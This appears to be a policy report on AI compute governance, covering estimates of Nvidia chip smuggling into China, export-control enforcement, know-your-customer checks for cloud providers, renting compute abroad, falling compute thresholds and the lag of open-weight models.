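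### How many chips the smugglers moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number once from diversion (chips leaving the legitimate supply chain) and once from resale (chips being sold in China). The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to be diverted and most are then resold.

The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI lowers this total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it for undiscovered cases. The second adjustment matters most. A count of 282,000 would mean a total of about 350,000 if investigators had found 80 per cent of all diversion, but 2.8 million if they had found 10 per cent. Epoch AI thinks they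 probably found around 25 per cent. Its median estimate after both adjustments is about 530,000.

To estimate resales, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists have found such dealers fairly easily, because selling controlled chips is legal inside China and dealers want customers to find them. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and then adds an allowance for buyers who import without a dealer. This gives a median estimate of about 700,000.

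Epoch AI combines the two by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing a random value for every uncertain input, calculating the result, and repeating this many times. Each run averages the two totals, with more weight on diversion. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. (The median is closer to the resale figure, despite the weighting, because both estimates allow for a small chance of a very large total, which pulls up the averages.)

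On the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, but the share could be as low as a fifth or as high as 57 per cent. These shares assume that China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, as Epoch AI's figures imply. The number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, but their computing power tripled because smugglers had moved on to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

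Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000. One is a prosecution involving the server maker Supermicro, and the other is Megaspeed, which denies diverting chips and has not been charged. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. If that were true, the diversion estimate would be much lower, but the resale estimate would not change.

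Epoch AI notes that its result is close to earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and from ChinaTalk. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its resale model on the CNAS method, so all three estimates could share the same mistake.

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, that would be 1.2 million chips, and more in H100-equivalents if many are newer. The public evidence is trade data. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they were first shipped. Most of that gap could be ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. However, the servers that reached China through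 Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues trace at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

The prices are good evidence that AI servers are reaching China through third countries, but they can't show how many of those servers lacked a required licence. Outsiders also can't easily check SemiAnalysis's 1.5-gigawatt figure, because the company sells the more detailed data behind it.

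C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched public records for individual purchases. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together these are worth less than 1 per cent of the value alleged in the Supermicro case. The records are more useful for identifying the buyers, and most of the institutions have ties to the government and the defence industry.

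Even Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. In 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, as Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

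### Cases in court

Most of the largest allegations are still unproven. Gerut describes the main cases as they stood in May 2026, and Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) covers the investigation that led to the Hao Global plea.

| Who | Goods | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A Supermicro co-founder and two others | $2.5 billion of AI servers | Charged; the co-founder pleaded not guilty |
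| Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Pleaded guilty |
| Two businessmen in the same investigation | H100s and H200s | Charged |
| Two men who allegedly used a Florida company | 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip | Prosecutors' account |
| Three men accused of trading through Thailand | 750 servers for $170 million; the purchase failed | Accused |
| Cadence | Chip design technology | Admitted in a plea agreement; agreed to pay $95 million |
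| Applied Materials | $126 million of chipmaking equipment | $252 million civil penalty |

The headline dollar figures in export-control cases can overstate how much hardware reached China. The Supermicro indictment alleges a $2.5 billion scheme, but it explicitly says that only some of the servers, worth $510 million, arrived there. In the Hao Global case, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China, based on the plea deal, but the headline figure of $160 million would have bought several times that many.

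The last two cases show that evasion also affects chokepoints other than finished AI chips. Cadence, the EDA company, admitted that employees had transferred design technology to a Chinese university that the US government links to nuclear weapons research.

Some controls worked. One supplier's compliance checks stopped the 750-server order, and another attempt by the same three men also failed. US agents disrupted two more shipments in the Florida case. These successes attract less attention than a billion-dollar indictment, and nobody knows how many smugglers gave up before placing an order.

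### Enforcement budgets and the sums at stake

The US government spent $122 million on enforcing export controls in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, an opinion piece by an analyst who wants tougher enforcement. The Supermicro case alone involves an alleged $2.5 billion, about 20 times as much. Congress has since given BIS another $44 million, and the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027, which would double the export control workforce.

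These comparisons make enforcement look weaker than it is, since a police force doesn't need a budget as large as the crimes it investigates. A better test is whether smuggling is still profitable given the chance of getting caught. One alleged dealer in Epoch AI's list bought about $50 million of chips and resold them for $103 million, a margin of $53 million before expenses. Suppose dealers have a 25 per cent chance of getting caught, and those caught lose the margin and pay a penalty. The penalty would have to exceed $159 million to make the deal unprofitable on average (0.75 × 53 = 0.25 × 159). Applied Materials paid twice the value of its illegal sales. For this dealer, the same multiple would be $206 million, which is enough to deter if the government can collect it. If the chance of getting caught rose to 50 per cent, any penalty above $53 million would be enough.

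Prison sentences change this calculation for the people involved, but not for a company with no assets or a broker whom US police can't reach. Investigations usually take years, so the chips may already be in use in China by the time anyone is arrested. In that case, the arrest stops future shipments but doesn't recover the chips already sent.

More inspections would probably be cheap relative to their effect. An AI server is a large, expensive machine, and much of the alleged smuggling went through a few big customers. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia's records showed only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Comparing the two figures was enough to reveal that about 50,000 chips were missing. Sastry and colleagues expected that officials' ability to count compute would be one of the advantages of governing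 it.

Officials must also want to act on what they find, and a larger budget would not help if they don't. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to it. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

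When Washington did act in November, suppliers responded within weeks. Nvidia reportedly asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Nanos and colleagues add that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Smugglers buy from the same suppliers as everyone else, so a government can cut their supply by restricting legitimate sales, though this also hurts customers who have done nothing wrong, and it could not cut off supply from a Chinese factory this way.

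### What the premium reveals

Someone who buys a smuggled chip pays more than the normal price, gets no support from Nvidia and may lose the shipment. In the make-or-buy model, all of this adds to the burden of buying, which the buyer accepts because the alternatives are worse. The $50 million of chips that resold for $103 million carried a markup of 106 per cent. In another alleged deal, $180 million of chips resold for $230 million, a 28 per cent markup. Because the buyers accepted these markups, a regulator's leverage over them was at least 28 to 106 per cent of the chips' original price. But the dealers collected the money, and Washington learned nothing about what the buyers were training and could attach no conditions. In these cases, the buyers still depended on the chips, but regulators could not use that dependence to influence them.

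Prices have since risen. By late October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $880,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server. These figures come from one person who spoke to Reuters. The H200 price is a poor measure of the US controls because Washington was licensing H200 sales at the time and Beijing was keeping most of the chips out. The Blackwell price is better evidence because the US ban still applied to those chips.

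A buyer might pay extra for Nvidia's chips because Huawei's are slower, because Huawei can't make enough of them, or because the buyer's software runs only on Nvidia's. High prices therefore don't necessarily mean that Chinese chips are bad. AI can help rewrite the software, but it does much less to increase the number of chips Huawei can make.

A shortage of chips is probably a large part of the explanation. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export legally, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. They would be unlikely to spend that much on a second-best foreign chip if they had enough good domestic ones. Demand also extends well beyond the largest companies. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150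 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found over $3 billion of computing projects planned around restricted Nvidia chips. That total includes buildings and power systems, and some of the chips may never have arrived.

The stockpile in Hong Kong shows that Chinese companies wanted H200s, while the Chinese government was willing to do without some computing power now to protect the market for Chinese chips. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so if the stockpile really held 600,000 H200s, Beijing was keeping out almost as much computing power as smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025, and about two-thirds as much as Huawei's chips will provide in 2026.

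### The chips behind leading Chinese models

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so V3, the model that first drew wide attention to Chinese AI, is not in itself evidence of smuggling.

Much less is public about newer models. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) states that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, but gives no evidence. It is also doubtful that this is true of every leading model, because two Chinese developers, iFlytek and Zhipu, have each announced models that they trained on Huawei's chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer cited in the article, says the training may have happened in data centres outside China. Renting chips abroad was generally legal before the November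 rule, so proof that a developer had used Blackwell chips would not show that it had smuggled them.

Beijing's policy is better evidence of what domestic chips can do. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training, but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. Beijing badly wants to stop depending on Nvidia, so it probably would not have made an exception for training unless it thought Chinese chips were not yet good enough or plentiful enough. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips suggests the same.

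Chinese developers have little reason to disclose which chips they used. Disclosing smuggled chips would mean admitting to evasion, and disclosing reliance on foreign chips might displease Beijing. A Chinese model's quality also depends on more than chip supply, since a developer can make up for some missing compute with better algorithms or by distillation from a stronger model.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese production?

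Huang has argued since at least 2025 that the controls backfire by giving Chinese companies a protected market and more government support. He said that year that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country". Nvidia would gain if Washington accepted this argument, but analysts who don't sell chips say something similar. In Ng's *Would Jensen Huang’s fall dent China’s AI ambitions?* (2026), they expect tighter controls to squeeze Chinese AI companies in the short term and perhaps to speed up domestic chip development.

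The market share Huang cites is probably too low. IDC, a market research firm, estimated that Nvidia still had 34 per cent of Chinese AI chip shipments in the first half of 2026. Huang was describing what Nvidia could sell directly, so the two figures measure different things. Still, Chinese chipmakers are less protected from competition if a third of their potential sales go to Nvidia anyway.

Defenders of the controls cite Chinese developers' own statements. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Justin Lin, who was leading Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving existing customers used up most of his team's computing power. These admissions are awkward for the companies, which makes them more believable. But American developers also complain about being short of compute, so the complaints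 alone can't show how much of the shortage the controls cause.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions, since the controls could make computing power scarce in China today and also lead China to produce more of it in 2032. They disagree about whether the later gain outweighs the present loss, which depends on how hard China would have tried to make its own chips without the controls.

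China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips before the October 2022 controls. Its first national chip fund dates from 2014, and its EUV project began around 2019, though by then Washington had put Huawei on a trade blacklist. But the share of equipment that Chinese chip factories bought from domestic suppliers more than tripled in the three years after the 2022 controls, which fits Huang's argument. The controls on finished chips came in at the same time as controls on chipmaking equipment, so their effects are hard to separate.

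Selling more chips to China might have been a good test of Huang's claim. If he is right, Huawei should lose orders when customers can buy from Nvidia, and Chinese investment in chips should slow. Washington allowed sales of the H20 and the H200, but both times Beijing limited imports before Chinese customers could switch. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. This weakens the case for selling now, since Beijing will protect its chipmakers whatever Washington allows. Huang could still be right about the past, because the earlier controls may have convinced Beijing that relying on Nvidia was dangerous.

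Three kinds of evidence would help settle the matter:

- **Orders from the companies that did get H200s.** Several large internet companies received about 10,000 each in 2026. If they then bought fewer Huawei chips than similar companies without H200s, foreign supply does displace domestic demand.
- **What limits Huawei's output.** Extra customers lead to more chips only if Huawei has the parts to make them. At present it is short of high-bandwidth memory, so the controls on finished chips probably add more to its profits than to its production. If memory became plentiful and output then rose as fast as orders, Huang's argument would be much stronger.
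- **The price of a Blackwell server in China compared with elsewhere.** If Chinese chips are catching up, the premium should shrink even while smuggling remains difficult. If it stays high for years, the controls are holding China back more than they are helping it.

The second seems the most informative because it distinguishes controls on chips from controls on the equipment and memory needed to make them. Huang's argument applies mainly to finished chips. A ban on memory also protects Chinese memory makers from competition, but it takes away something Huawei needs immediately.

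### Has AI made evasion easier?

AI plays no part in the cases that Gerut and Arnold & Porter describe. The people involved allegedly organised their deals through intermediaries and ordinary messaging apps, and several of the schemes began in 2023 or 2024, when AI agents could do little on their own. These cases are few, dated and limited to smugglers who got caught, so they are weak evidence of what others are doing in late 2026.

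AI could in principle help smugglers by making convincing paperwork easier to produce, but paperwork doesn't seem to have been their main difficulty in these cases. They needed tens of millions of dollars, people willing to risk prison, and a supplier with thousands of scarce chips, and AI provides none of these. Exporters and investigators can also use AI to check customers or to search trade records for price anomalies like the one SemiAnalysis found, but training data for spotting smugglers is scarce because so few cases have reached a conviction.

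AI could also make smuggled chips more useful after they arrive. Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems, which matters more as the systems become larger and harder to run. An AI agent that could diagnose faults and write the missing software would make up for some of the lost support, though it couldn't supply replacement parts.

AI's clearest effect on chip smuggling so far is that dealers earn far more from each smuggled server. Chinese companies want more chips because more people are using their AI products, and that demand helped triple the asking price of an H200 server in a year. Penalties and inspections that were enough to deter smuggling in 2025 may therefore no longer work.

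## Can developers escape customer checks by cloud providers?

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, similar to those banks have followed for decades, would require these providers to check their largest customers. For American cloud providers, such rules are still mostly a proposal, because no general rule requires them to identify the companies that train frontier models on their machines. The main exception is a set of rules on Chinese customers, which the US government tightened in November 2026.

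### How a KYC scheme would work

Egan and Heim (2023) set out the basic plan for customer checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They would check only customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, which at the time meant a handful of companies. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) worked out what a provider can measure without reading its customers' code or data.

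The provider first identifies the customer by collecting proof of incorporation, the names of the directors, and the identity of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who holds at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it. It checks these against government registries and the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need special licences. The customer also explains what the computing is for. This process is not very demanding, since companies already give similar documents to their banks, and orders of this size usually go through a sales team anyway.

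Next, the provider measures use by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time the customer has them, and the fraction of their capacity that a typical job uses. It needs only its billing records to do this. At 34 per cent of capacity, 38,000 Nvidia H100s would do 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Heim and colleagues say it would take around 60,000 chips under the same conditions, but by this arithmetic 60,000 would do about 1.6 × 10²⁶.

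Those records don't show whether the customer trained one large model, trained fifty small ones or answered requests from users. Data on power draw and network traffic help distinguish these uses. In one test that Heim and colleagues describe, software trained on such data from an academic cluster distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. But in most such studies the researchers ran the jobs themselves under controlled conditions, and an error rate of 5 per cent may be too high if every alarm means reporting a customer to the government. A customer could also disguise a job, though this would probably slow it down.

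Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. The provider would report customers who match a high-risk profile defined by the government, such as companies with unexplained funding or strong links to a country of concern. It would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks. The cloud appeals to regulators largely because a provider can end a customer's access the same day, whereas nobody can take back a chip once an exporter has shipped it.

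A developer could escape the checks by training a model in stages with several providers and staying below the threshold at each. Some bank customers do something similar, known as structuring. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so these customers split their money into smaller deposits. To catch developers who do this, Heim and colleagues would have providers monitor the rate of use as well as the total. Someone who rents 38,000 H100s for 30 days does only a third of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but would reach it in 90 days at that rate. Providers would still have to share information with one another, and antitrust law may limit what competitors can share.

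Shell companies are another way around the checks. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American rule requiring companies to name their owners would help, but the Treasury dropped that requirement for US companies in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Cloud providers could investigate ownership themselves. This would be much less of a burden for a provider with a few dozen customers of this size than for a bank with millions of account holders.

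### What the law requires today

| Date | US measure | What it would ask or asks of providers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Executive order on malicious cyber activity | Identify foreign customers | Led to the 2024 proposal |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 on AI | Report foreign customers who train models above 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| January 2024 | Commerce Department proposal | Verify all foreign customers and report their large training runs | Not final when the 2023 order fell |
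| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Meet conditions for receiving chips abroad | Dropped in May 2025, mostly rescinded in November 2026 |
| January 2026 | Licensing policy for some chips sold to China | Check customers and screen remote users | In force |
| January 2026 | Remote Access Security Act | Comply with export controls on remote use of chips | Passed by the House, 369 to 22 |
| June 2026 | Cloud Security Act | Report suspected misuse, voluntarily | Introduced |
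| November 2026 | Interim rule on remote access | Get a licence to serve large Chinese customers abroad | In force since 19 November |

The 2024 proposal came closest to the scheme that Egan and Heim had in mind. It was broader in that it covered every foreign customer of a cloud provider, however small, and narrower in that it covered no American ones. Under the 2023 order, American developers had to report their own large training runs, but nobody was responsible for checking their reports. Revoking the order ended that requirement and removed the main legal reason for cloud providers to report.

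The January 2026 policy imposes customer checks, but only on a narrow group. The Federal Register (2026) sets out the conditions for selling certain chips to China, including the H200. The company receiving the chips must have "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out prohibited users, and the applicant must list any remote users who are in China or seven other places, or have a parent company there. These duties come with a chip licence, so a provider that never applies for one doesn't have them.

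Congress has shown interest in customer checks but has not yet created a general duty to carry them out. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains that the Remote Access Security Act would explicitly extend the government's export control powers to foreigners who use controlled hardware over the internet. The bill passed the House by a large majority, which suggests that the idea is not very controversial. But two members who introduced the Cloud Security Act five months later still described remote access as a major loophole, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Their bill would allow, but not require, providers to report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department.

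An American provider renting chips to an American developer has almost no AI-specific duty to check what the developer is doing. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but not on their cloud providers. Most developers therefore have no check to escape, and the useful question in their case is whether a know-your-customer law would work if a government passed one. Even a good law would need enforcement. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports from other banks rose sharply.

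### Owning the data centre

Developers can avoid customer checks most simply by not using a cloud provider. Going by their announcements, the largest developers differ a good deal in how much they rely on one.

| Developer | Who runs its main clusters |
|---|---|
| Google | Google |
| Meta | Mostly Meta, although funds managed by Blue Owl own most of its joint venture in Louisiana |
| xAI | xAI, which belongs to SpaceX |
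| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle and others; Microsoft is also a shareholder |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google and others; both are also shareholders. In November 2025 Anthropic announced data centres of its own with Fluidstack, a cloud company |

For customer checks, legal ownership matters less than who operates the computers and keeps the records. Meta's partner in Louisiana owns most of a building but has no reason to know what Meta trains there. OpenAI rents machines in Abilene, Texas, but Oracle runs them and could tell a regulator how many chips OpenAI used and for how long.

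Google, Meta and xAI do most of their work without an outside cloud provider that could keep records of it. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to a company's internal computing too, and a legislature could easily write that into law. Egan and Heim thought it would probably take a new executive order, because the 2021 order concerned companies that sell computing to others. The harder problem is that a know-your-customer scheme amounts to self-reporting when the provider and the customer are the same company. An official can compare the training compute declared by a developer that rents with its provider's bill, but if the developer owns its hardware, both figures come from the same company, which gains from understating them.

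Heim and colleagues propose several partial replacements for cloud providers' checks: spot checks, rewards for whistleblowers, licences for large data centres, and a registry of who owns advanced chips. The registry seems the most useful, because a count of a company's chips sets an upper limit on what it could have trained. The company may have trained far less, though, since it might have used the chips to answer customers' requests instead. The 2023 order also required owners to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. That rule would have covered self-owned clusters, but not the 38,000 H100s in the example above.

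Renting from a cloud provider doesn't guarantee independent reporting either. Microsoft profits when OpenAI grows, and Amazon and Google profit when Anthropic does, so Heim and colleagues worry that provider and developer might collude on false reports. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it might instead be strict for competitive reasons, and Anthropic might reasonably object to a competitor keeping a detailed record of its training runs.

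AI has so far done little to make this exit cheaper. Google ran its own data centres long before language models existed. In terms of the make-or-buy model, a data centre is nearly all physical cost: chips, buildings, cooling and a connection to the grid. AI has helped mainly by attracting the money. Nor is there much sign that developers build to avoid regulators, given how little regulation there is to avoid. They want capacity sooner and at lower cost. But if Congress passed a KYC law in 2028 that covered only companies renting to others, it might find that several of the developers it had in mind were no longer anyone's customers. (It could still find their data centres, through power supplies and building permits.)

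### Renting abroad

A developer that can't buy chips, or doesn't want its own government watching, may be able to rent them in another country. Renting abroad was long the easiest lawful way for Chinese developers to use Nvidia's best hardware. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), BIS required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, including its foreign subsidiaries. But a Chinese company could generally rent the chips without a licence if a Malaysian or Indonesian company bought them.

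The *Wall Street Journal* documented such an arrangement in 2025. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, arranged to use them. The *Financial Times* reported the same year that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres. Washington itself has directed Chinese companies abroad, by requiring that most of the H200s it allowed ByteDance and Tencent stay outside the mainland. When the November rule came out, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

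BIS (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around its chip controls. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already serve such companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

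"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it operates on. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, that is roughly 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of capacity, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore also covers clusters far too small for frontier training, including those that Chinese companies use for experiments and for serving customers.

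Washington has no general authority over a Malaysian data centre, but it can impose these conditions because the data centre runs on American-designed chips and its operator will want more of them. Its leverage over foreign clouds therefore depends on its leverage over chips. A data centre running only on Huawei's chips would not need Washington's permission to serve anyone. Huawei makes too few chips for that to matter much at present, but if China became self-sufficient in AI chips and began exporting them, the November rule would weaken along with the chip controls.

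The rule already has gaps. It depends on what exporters and operators know about their customers, so a customer could evade it by hiding its parent company well. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres that share work, but a company that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites would seem to stay under the limit. This arrangement would work well for running many copies of a finished model, but poorly for training a large one, which needs fast connections between its chips. AI agents may make such arrangements easier to manage by moving software between providers and dividing up the work, though the deals that journalists have found didn't need agents and took little more than a contract and an internet connection.

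The rule also appears not to stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States, because it applies to chips that leave the country. There is a case for allowing such rentals. Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds would push customers towards Chinese hardware, whereas access through an American provider lets the US government see how much they use and cut it off. The first part of that argument is weaker now, because the Chinese government pushes its companies towards Chinese chips regardless of US policy. The second part still holds, but only if providers are required to monitor what these customers use. At present, a Chinese developer renting chips in Virginia might attract less official attention than one renting them in Johor.

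### Needing less compute

Any threshold in operations assumes that a dangerous model takes a lot of them to train. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better algorithms make training about six times as efficient each year. If a certain capability needs 10²⁶ operations today, then after *t* years it needs

10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

This falls to 10²⁵ when 6ᵗ = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years. The developer in the earlier example would then need 3,800 H100s for 90 days instead of 38,000. After another 1.3 years it would need 380, about half the number that triggers the November rule on foreign data centres.

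A government could lower its threshold to keep up, and Egan and Heim expected regular revisions for this reason. To keep catching the same capability, it would have to cut the threshold by five-sixths every year. Each cut would bring more companies into the scheme. Eventually the scheme would cover universities and ordinary businesses, and lose its main practical advantage of applying to very few customers.

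Sixfold is an average, and it may overstate what most developers can do. Leading companies don't publish their best methods, so a newcomer might be a year or two behind on efficiency as well as on hardware. But AI could also make the figure too low, because AI systems increasingly help to design and run the experiments that produce new algorithms. If they raised the yearly gain from sixfold to twentyfold, the time for a tenfold saving would fall from about 15 months to about 9. Of the three exits, AI does most to open this one, because the work consists of ideas, code and computing time rather than construction or manufacturing.

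There is now direct evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less training compute than that. Some of these advanced the frontier. Kaplan also said that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Officials chose the threshold in 2023 to catch the next generation of models, and it looked cautious then, but under it several of the best models of 2026 would have gone unreported.

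Kaplan's remark about public estimates can also be read as an argument for KYC. If outsiders can't tell from a model's behaviour how much computing went into it, a regulator must ask the developer or its provider, and can check the developer's figure only against the provider's.

The usual reply is that developers who become more efficient still buy at least as much computing power, and use it to train better models and serve more people. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Besides the final training run, developers use compute for experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that total development takes two to four times as much compute as the final run. A model whose final run took 5 × 10²⁵ operations would then have used 1 to 2 × 10²⁶ in all, so it would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ only if the provider counted all of the customer's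 computing.

This reply seems right about today's leading companies. They are still among the world's largest users of computing power, so a provider would almost certainly notice them. A regulator could identify them by setting a threshold on total use or cluster size, and would not have to revise it every year. But the reply doesn't help with developers who are content to reach last year's frontier, for whom the sixfold saving matters. Providers can therefore keep using KYC to identify the leading developers for some time, but it will work much less well for identifying everyone who can build a model of a given capability. For risks such as help with biological weapons, that wider group may be the one that matters.

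### Checking customers at the point of use

Providers could also apply checks to inference, when customers run finished models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the EU and American thresholds and Britain's voluntary benchmarks do not cover inference. Yet developers can now get better results from a model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and choosing the best, which reduces the training needed for a given capability. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that would need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length.

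Some of the computation saved in training is then needed to run the model. A model with 100 billion active parameters does about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it processes. Processing 500 trillion tokens therefore takes 10²⁶ operations, as many as a frontier training run. A popular service would thus be as conspicuous to its cloud provider as a developer training a frontier model. But using the same model for one harmful project would take a tiny fraction of that computation.

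Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are also harder to carry out when a company sells access to a model. A customer training a model signs a large contract and stays for months, whereas a company selling access receives large numbers of small requests, many from other programs. It can ask every account holder for identity documents, but a determined user can open many accounts. Looking at what people ask the model would reveal more, but it would intrude on their privacy far more than counting chip-hours does.

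Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that commercial providers already had the underlying technology for fifteen. The ratings cover whether the technology exists, not whether it would survive an attack. They are one researcher's judgments, although a second rater gave the same score to five of the seven methods that both rated. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Restrictions built into a model also fail once a user can retrain it.

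## Can open models, generated data and AI-written software replace purchased ones?

Checking customers at the point of use requires a company that sits between the user and the model. People who use Claude or GPT send every request to a company's servers, so that company can set terms, watch for misuse and close accounts. An open-weight model has no such company once someone has downloaded it. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, publishing the weights permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor every user, fix the safeguards or withdraw the model. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

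Companies that sell training data or software have a weaker hold over their customers. They can refuse a sale or stop providing updates, but they usually learn little about what the buyer is building.

### How many months open models are behind

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding the closed model that the best open model now matches and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* does this for general ability and particular skills. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have run their own tests.

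| Who measured it, and when | What they tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 in five fields, including mathematics and software | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of half-built furniture | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |

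The true lag is probably towards the upper end of this range. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. AISI also found a longer lag on multi-step simulated attacks than on short tasks, though it ran fewer of the attacks.

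It isn't clear that the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from 3 months in October 2025 to 4 in May 2026, a change too small to mean much.

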